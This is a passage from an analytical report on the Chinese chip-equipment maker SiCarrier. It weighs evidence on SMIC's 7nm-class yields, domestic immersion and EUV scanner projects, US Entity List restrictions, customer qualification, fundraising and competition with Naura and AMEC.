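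Comparing the two countries' chips by density also makes China's look better than they are, because density doesn't measure power efficiency. The Kirin's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core design and part from the manufacturing process.

Large AI chips are harder to make than phone chips because a bigger chip is more likely to contain a defect. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips because of low yields. Tom's Hardware reported that SemiAnalysis has estimated SMIC's 7nm defect density at about 0.14, around twice TSMC's figure for its N5 and N6 processes. If this means defects per square centimetre, as is usual, and the defects fall at random, about 82% of chips the size of the Kirin 9030 (1.4 square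 centimetres) would have none, compared with about 38% of AI chips of 7 square centimetres. Designers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts, so the usable share could be higher, but N+3 is newer than the 7nm process and may well have more defects.

None of this shows that SiCarrier's machines work at 7nm. A teardown reveals a chip's dimensions but not who made the tools used to produce it. According to 3DTested, SMIC reached N+3 with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools, and there is no public evidence that SiCarrier's were among them.

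### SiCarrier and China's immersion scanner

In March 2025, TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese site anue, reported that SiCarrier claimed to have developed lithography machines for 28nm chips. SiCarrier also planned an upgraded version for 2026 that would be compatible with equipment from ASML and Applied Materials. That plan may have been about SiCarrier's tools in general, because Applied Materials does not sell lithography machines. Nikkei also reported that SiCarrier had machines for 28nm and older nodes, and Tom's Hardware suggested that the company might have left them out of its catalogue to keep them secret. SiCarrier had no lithography machine on its exhibition stand in March 2025 or October 2026, and it left lithography out of its 2025 fundraising.

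These reports most likely refer to a scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025) cites a September 2025 Financial Times report that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner and that SiCarrier was one of the start-up's shareholders. Most of the scanner's parts were Chinese. According to van Gerven's *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (2025), it could make 28nm chips and, with multiple patterning, perhaps 7nm ones. heise online's *7 nanometers* pointed out that the scanner would not let China print finer features than before, since SMIC already has ASML scanners that do the same job. A Chinese scanner would matter mainly if foreign governments stopped ASML from selling or servicing its machines in China.

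The project then seems to have moved to another company. In July 2026 an unnamed source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group had begun to mass-produce immersion scanners after taking in teams from Yuliangsheng and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest scanner maker. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reported that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address. But Aishengna's only two shareholders are Shanghai state companies, so SiCarrier has no direct stake in it. SiCarrier may still have rights to the technology through Yuliangsheng, though nobody has published evidence that it does.

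"Mass production" overstates Aishengna's output. The Information, an American technology news site, reported a plan for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026. Chinese media compared the Chinese machine to an ASML model introduced in 2008, according to All About Industries. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) reported that some critical parts still come from Japan and that delays at Chinese suppliers have slowed production.

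Sources disagree about how far along the first machines are. Potkin's source expected further testing, and The Information expected deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT later in the year. Two days after the Reuters report, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said Aishengna had already delivered the first five. Either way, the scanners were still on trial in mid-2026, and no later report shows one in volume production.

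A fab also has to pair each scanner with a machine that coats and develops the photoresist, and Tokyo Electron had 89% of the market for those machines in 2022. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for immersion lithography. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in June 2026 that a commercially viable Chinese scanner for 7nm chips would arrive between 2032 and 2038, Tom's Hardware reported. The news about Aishengna came after that forecast and makes the later dates look somewhat less likely.

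SMEE has also continued under its own name. In November 2026 it showed new scanners for front-end production and claimed that more than 90% of their key components were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Some caution is warranted because its 2011 193nm prototype never achieved sustained sales, and one of its shareholders retracted a 2023 claim that SMEE had developed a 28nm machine.

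### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

China's EUV project is at a much earlier stage. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. Two people familiar with the project said the main obstacle was the optics, because the team could not obtain mirrors like those Carl Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that the prototype had still made no chips by August 2026.

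Reuters' sources said that Huawei coordinates the companies and research institutes involved, but the article does not mention SiCarrier. Al Habtoor Research Centre later wrote that Huawei ran the project through "its internal SiCarrier initiative". This is weak evidence that SiCarrier has a central role, especially since the company is not a Huawei unit. The Financial Times gave better evidence of some involvement in September 2025, when it reported that SiCarrier was investing in EUV development. That money could have gone to the Shenzhen prototype, to one of its suppliers or to a separate effort.

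## Who buys SiCarrier's tools, and what have US controls changed?

Some Chinese foundries have bought SiCarrier's machines, but public evidence does not show which of them use the machines in volume production. US controls restrict what SiCarrier can buy, but do not stop these foundries from buying its machines. The controls also give Chinese fabs a reason to try SiCarrier's tools.

### The Entity List rule

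The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, added SiCarrier to its Entity List in a rule that took effect on 2 December 2024. The rule, *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), added 140 names, including Shenzhen SiCarrier Technologies and Shenzhen Xinkailai Industrial Machinery, which is almost certainly another English name for Industrial Machines. Both companies have addresses in the same building of an industrial park in Shenzhen's Longgang district.

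The bureau also listed six aliases for Technologies, including "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" and "Huawei Starlight Department". These two are the best official support for the claim that SiCarrier grew out of a Huawei unit, and they give the unit's name. But the bureau published no evidence for the aliases, and people in the industry could have used a Huawei name for a company that Huawei never owned.

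The bureau said it listed SiCarrier and nine other companies because they "pose a significant risk" of contributing to Huawei's efforts to help China make advanced chips domestically, which the US government connects with military modernization. The group includes the scanner start-up Yuliangsheng and the memory maker SwaySure. The bureau's rules allow it to list a company based on risk alone, so the listing is not a finding that SiCarrier broke a law. The bureau added Naura and several other Chinese toolmakers to the list on the same day, but for helping to make chips for military use.

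Anyone sending SiCarrier an item covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security will normally refuse. The rules cover American goods, software and technology, as well as foreign products with more than a set share of American content, usually 25%. They also apply to resale within China, so a distributor in Shanghai needs a licence to sell SiCarrier an American valve.

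A stricter rule on foreign-made goods, known as Footnote 5, does not apply to SiCarrier. It extends the licence requirement to certain goods made abroad with American technology, even if they contain few American parts. A Japanese company can therefore still sell SiCarrier a pump with little American content, unless another US rule or Japan's own controls prevent it. The bureau applied Footnote 5 to 16 organisations that make advanced chips or might later make them, including several SMIC companies, PengXinWei and SwaySure. These organisations buy finished machines, many from Japan and Europe, whereas SiCarrier buys parts.

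The December 2024 rule left AMEC with easier access to American parts than SiCarrier or Naura. The bureau removed AMEC, at the company's request, from a programme that let approved Chinese companies receive some American goods without individual licences, but did not add it to the Entity List.

### What a toolmaker loses

An etcher contains vacuum pumps, valves, gas flow controllers, sensors, a wafer-handling robot and a generator that supplies radio-frequency power to the plasma. American companies such as MKS and Advanced Energy are major suppliers of the generators and flow controllers. A substitute generator with the same power rating may respond a little faster or slower, which changes the plasma and therefore the shape of the etched hole. SiCarrier would then have to retune the machine, and a fab that had already approved it might want to repeat part of the qualification.

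The restrictions also cover design software and technical advice. Repairs usually involve spare parts, software or technical data, any of which can require a licence under the Entity List, although the list does not ban repair work itself.

A second rule issued the same day added to these restrictions by creating eight new categories of controlled items and revising eight others, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). They cover chipmaking equipment, related software and technology, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in AI chips. One category includes technology that raises the hourly output of certain scanners by more than 1%. Such controls can slow a Chinese toolmaker even after it has a working machine, because much of the remaining work is making small improvements in speed and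 reliability.

The listing's effect on SiCarrier is hard to judge without knowing which parts in its machines are foreign. The March 2025 catalogue is also weak evidence, because SiCarrier presented it less than four months after the listing and must have designed most of those machines when it faced fewer restrictions. Machines it builds in 2026 and later will be better evidence of whether it can do without American parts.

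### The rule on subsidiaries

SiCarrier's subsidiaries Long Sight and Qiyunfang, which make test instruments and design software, are not among the 140 names. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to extend Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the list, but in November 2025 it suspended the rule for a year. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027.

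If the rule takes effect again, it will cover both subsidiaries as long as SiCarrier Technologies owns at least half of each. Selling a quarter of a unit to outside investors, as Shenzhen tried to do in 2025, would not be enough to avoid it.

### How far the tools have got with customers

The evidence for SiCarrier's tools is strongest for delivery, weaker for testing and weakest for volume production. After the toolmaker delivers a machine, the fab runs test wafers and compares the results with those of its existing machines. The fab uses the tool in volume production only if it passes, which can be long after the purchase.

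Three sources told Pan and colleagues in May 2025 that some Chinese foundries had bought SiCarrier equipment, partly to show support for a government venture. Given these purchases and TechInsights' finding on sales of measuring tools, SiCarrier has very likely delivered machines, but purchases made partly to show support are weak evidence of how well the machines work.

Two of the Reuters sources said that most of the product line was still in development and not ready for production. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, wrote in March 2025 that it seemed "nearly impossible" for such a young company to have developed such complex machines and completed the necessary trials. DIGITIMES also wrote that long qualification periods cast doubt on SiCarrier's near-term prospects. All three assessments date from 2025, and SiCarrier may have qualified some tools since then.

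**Volume production.** Shenzhen News wrote in October 2026 that all 31 tools from the Shanghai fair were ready for mass production. This is weak evidence, because the city owns SiCarrier and the article did not name a fab that uses them. "Mass production" can also mean that SiCarrier can build a machine in quantity, whether or not a chipmaker uses it. The Reuters sources are more credible on the state of the tools in early 2025, since they described a weakness the company had no reason to advertise.

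Press reports in the autumn of 2025 linked SiCarrier with SMIC and Hua Hong, China's two largest foundries, and put its orders at more than 10 billion yuan as of September. If that figure is right, customers had ordered far more than a token amount. But it doesn't show how much equipment SiCarrier had delivered, and toolmakers often cannot count the full price as revenue until the customer accepts the machine. The reports also appeared while SiCarrier was looking for investors, which gave people close to the company a reason to talk up demand.

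### Why some fabs hesitate

Three of the Reuters sources said foundries were reluctant to use SiCarrier's tools because they feared trade secrets might reach Huawei. One of the three considered this a bigger problem than the products themselves.

The fear is reasonable because toolmakers often see their customers' recipes, which set the gas flows, temperature, pressure, power and time for each step. Recipes take years to develop and account for much of the difference between a good fab and a bad one. When a new etcher leaves too much material at the bottom of a hole, the toolmaker's engineers need to see the recipe and the measurements to find out why. Huawei has lent staff to SiCarrier, and press reports link Huawei to chip plants that compete with SiCarrier's potential customers. The memory maker CXMT, for example, would have reason to worry if Huawei is backing its rival SwaySure.

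This could slow SiCarrier's technical progress as well as its sales, because a toolmaker learns most from problems on its customers' production lines. One source said SiCarrier would have to separate completely from Huawei to grow big, and would still need several years after that to test and improve its products. But separating would end the close cooperation that probably helped it develop so many machines so quickly.

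### Do SiCarrier's tools help make Ascend chips?

SiCarrier's tools may be used to make Ascend chips, but no public source traces one of its machines to an Ascend production line. The case for that connection depends on several claims, some much better supported than others.

Analysts and the press generally name SMIC as the main Chinese manufacturer of Ascend processors. The best physical evidence that SMIC makes advanced chips for Huawei comes from a phone chip. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) describes the teardown that traced the Kirin 9030 to SMIC's N+3 process. That teardown does not show where Huawei gets its Ascend chips, and some of them did not come from China. In 2025 TechInsights took apart samples of the Ascend 910C and found silicon made by TSMC. Even a confirmed sale of SiCarrier tools to SMIC would not show that they are used to make advanced chips,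 because SMIC has many fabs and most of them make older kinds of chips.

The other possible buyers are the Huawei-linked plants in Shenzhen. PengXinWei could make processors, and SwaySure could supply memory. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* describes claims that Huawei controls at least 11 fabs and wants SwaySure to make high-bandwidth memory for Ascend. Huawei denies this. The Entity List rule shows one link between two alleged members of this network, SwaySure and another Shenzhen company, Pengxinxu, which have an address on the same three floors of an office building. But the rule contains no evidence that either has bought a SiCarrier machine.

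These plants would still be natural customers. Footnote 5 makes it harder for them to import machines, and if Huawei does back them, they would have less reason than other fabs to worry about information leaking to Huawei.

| Link | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SiCarrier to Chinese foundries | Unnamed sources; TechInsights on measuring tools | Reported, buyers not named |
| SiCarrier to SMIC or Hua Hong | Press reports | Reported, stage of use unclear |
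| SMIC to Huawei's Kirin 9030 | Teardown | Documented |
| SMIC to Ascend | Analysts and press reports | Widely reported |
| SiCarrier to Huawei-linked plants in Shenzhen | Shared city investor, ties to Huawei | Inferred |
| SiCarrier to Ascend production | The links above taken together | Inferred |

SiCarrier's measuring tools are the most likely of its products to have reached an advanced production line, because leading fabs have already bought some and they are less risky to use than etchers. If an inspection machine misses a defect, the fab can check the wafer on another machine, but a bad etch ruins the wafer.

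### Fundraising and forecasts

In May 2025 Pan and colleagues reported that Shenzhen wanted to raise $2.8 billion by selling about 25% of a SiCarrier unit, at a valuation of 80 billion yuan ($11 billion). The unit did not include the lithography business. Most of the money would go into research. State companies, state funds and private investors had shown interest, and one source expected the round to close within weeks.

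Later that year, TrendForce, citing STAR Market Daily, reported that SiCarrier was in its second round of outside financing and had reached a valuation of 65 billion yuan, again excluding lithography. That is almost a fifth less than the earlier 80 billion yuan, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The earlier valuation seems to include the new investors' money, since a quarter of it is 20 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion. Without that money, the unit would have been worth 60 billion yuan. If the later figure excludes new money, the valuation had risen slightly.

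The mention of a second round suggests that the first had closed, though neither report gives the final amount or names the investors. National Business Daily still listed the city as sole owner of SiCarrier Technologies in October 2026, but the city was selling shares in a unit, not the parent, so the fundraising may still have succeeded.

TrendForce also reported forecasts that Jiemian attributed to unnamed sources. The sources expected revenue, excluding lithography, of 4.5 billion yuan in 2025, 7.5 billion in 2026 and 16.9 billion in 2028. They also projected a profit of 2 billion yuan by 2027, when the company would proceed with a stock market listing. The revenue forecasts imply growth of 67% in 2026 and about 50% a year over the following two years, which is fast even for a young company in a growing market.

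Forecast revenue for 2025 and 2026 totals 12 billion yuan, and the reported orders of more than 10 billion yuan would cover most of it. This is only modest support for the forecasts, since both sets of figures may come from people involved in the same fundraising. A valuation of 65 billion yuan would be more than 14 times the forecast revenue for 2025, so investors would also need to believe the forecasts for later years.

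### SiCarrier beside Naura and AMEC

Four people familiar with SiCarrier's goals told Reuters that the company wants to overtake Naura and AMEC. Reuters reviewed 92 Chinese patents that the two SiCarrier companies filed between October 2022 and March 2025, and found plans for a much wider range of machines than either rival offers.

SiCarrier still sells far less than Naura and AMEC. Naura reported revenue of 27.3 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2025, and AMEC reported 8.1 billion. SiCarrier's sales forecast for all of 2025 is about a sixth of Naura's nine-month figure and just over half of AMEC's. Even the forecast for 2026 is below AMEC's revenue for those nine months.

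All three companies have room to grow. Reuters, using TechInsights data, put China's spending on wafer fabrication equipment since 2020 at $128 billion, and almost nine-tenths of the equipment it bought in 2024 was foreign. Localization varies widely by type of tool. CSET estimates that the Chinese share of world sales in 2024 ranged from 11% in dry etch to under 1% in atomic layer deposition.

Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home, so their shares of world sales understate how much Chinese fabs rely on them. If China bought 40% of the world's dry etchers, for example, an 11% world share would be more than a quarter of Chinese purchases. SiCarrier's best opening is probably in metrology and inspection. Two of the Reuters sources thought so too, because no Chinese company dominates that market, whereas in etch SiCarrier has to win orders away from AMEC and Naura.

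### Protection and shortage

US controls have helped SiCarrier by making the supply of foreign machines less dependable. A fab that might lose access to machines from Applied Materials or KLA has reason to try a Chinese alternative, even a worse one. In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities also required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies, with some flexibility for advanced lines that lacked suitable Chinese machines.

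But this protection does not favour SiCarrier over its Chinese rivals. A fab that has to buy a Chinese etcher can choose AMEC, which has a long record in production, no known tie to Huawei and better access to American parts. SiCarrier gains most where Chinese competition is weak, such as in inspection and atomic layer deposition. But toolmakers in those fields need very good components, which the controls make harder to get, and a lot of data from working fabs, which are less willing to share it because they fear leaks to Huawei.

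The effect of US controls on SiCarrier probably differs by node. For older chips, Chinese fabs can still buy many foreign machines, so SiCarrier has to compete on price and quality. For advanced chips, the controls have removed much of the foreign competition, so fabs are most willing to buy from SiCarrier. But these machines are also the hardest for it to build, because they have to be more precise and the missing parts matter more.
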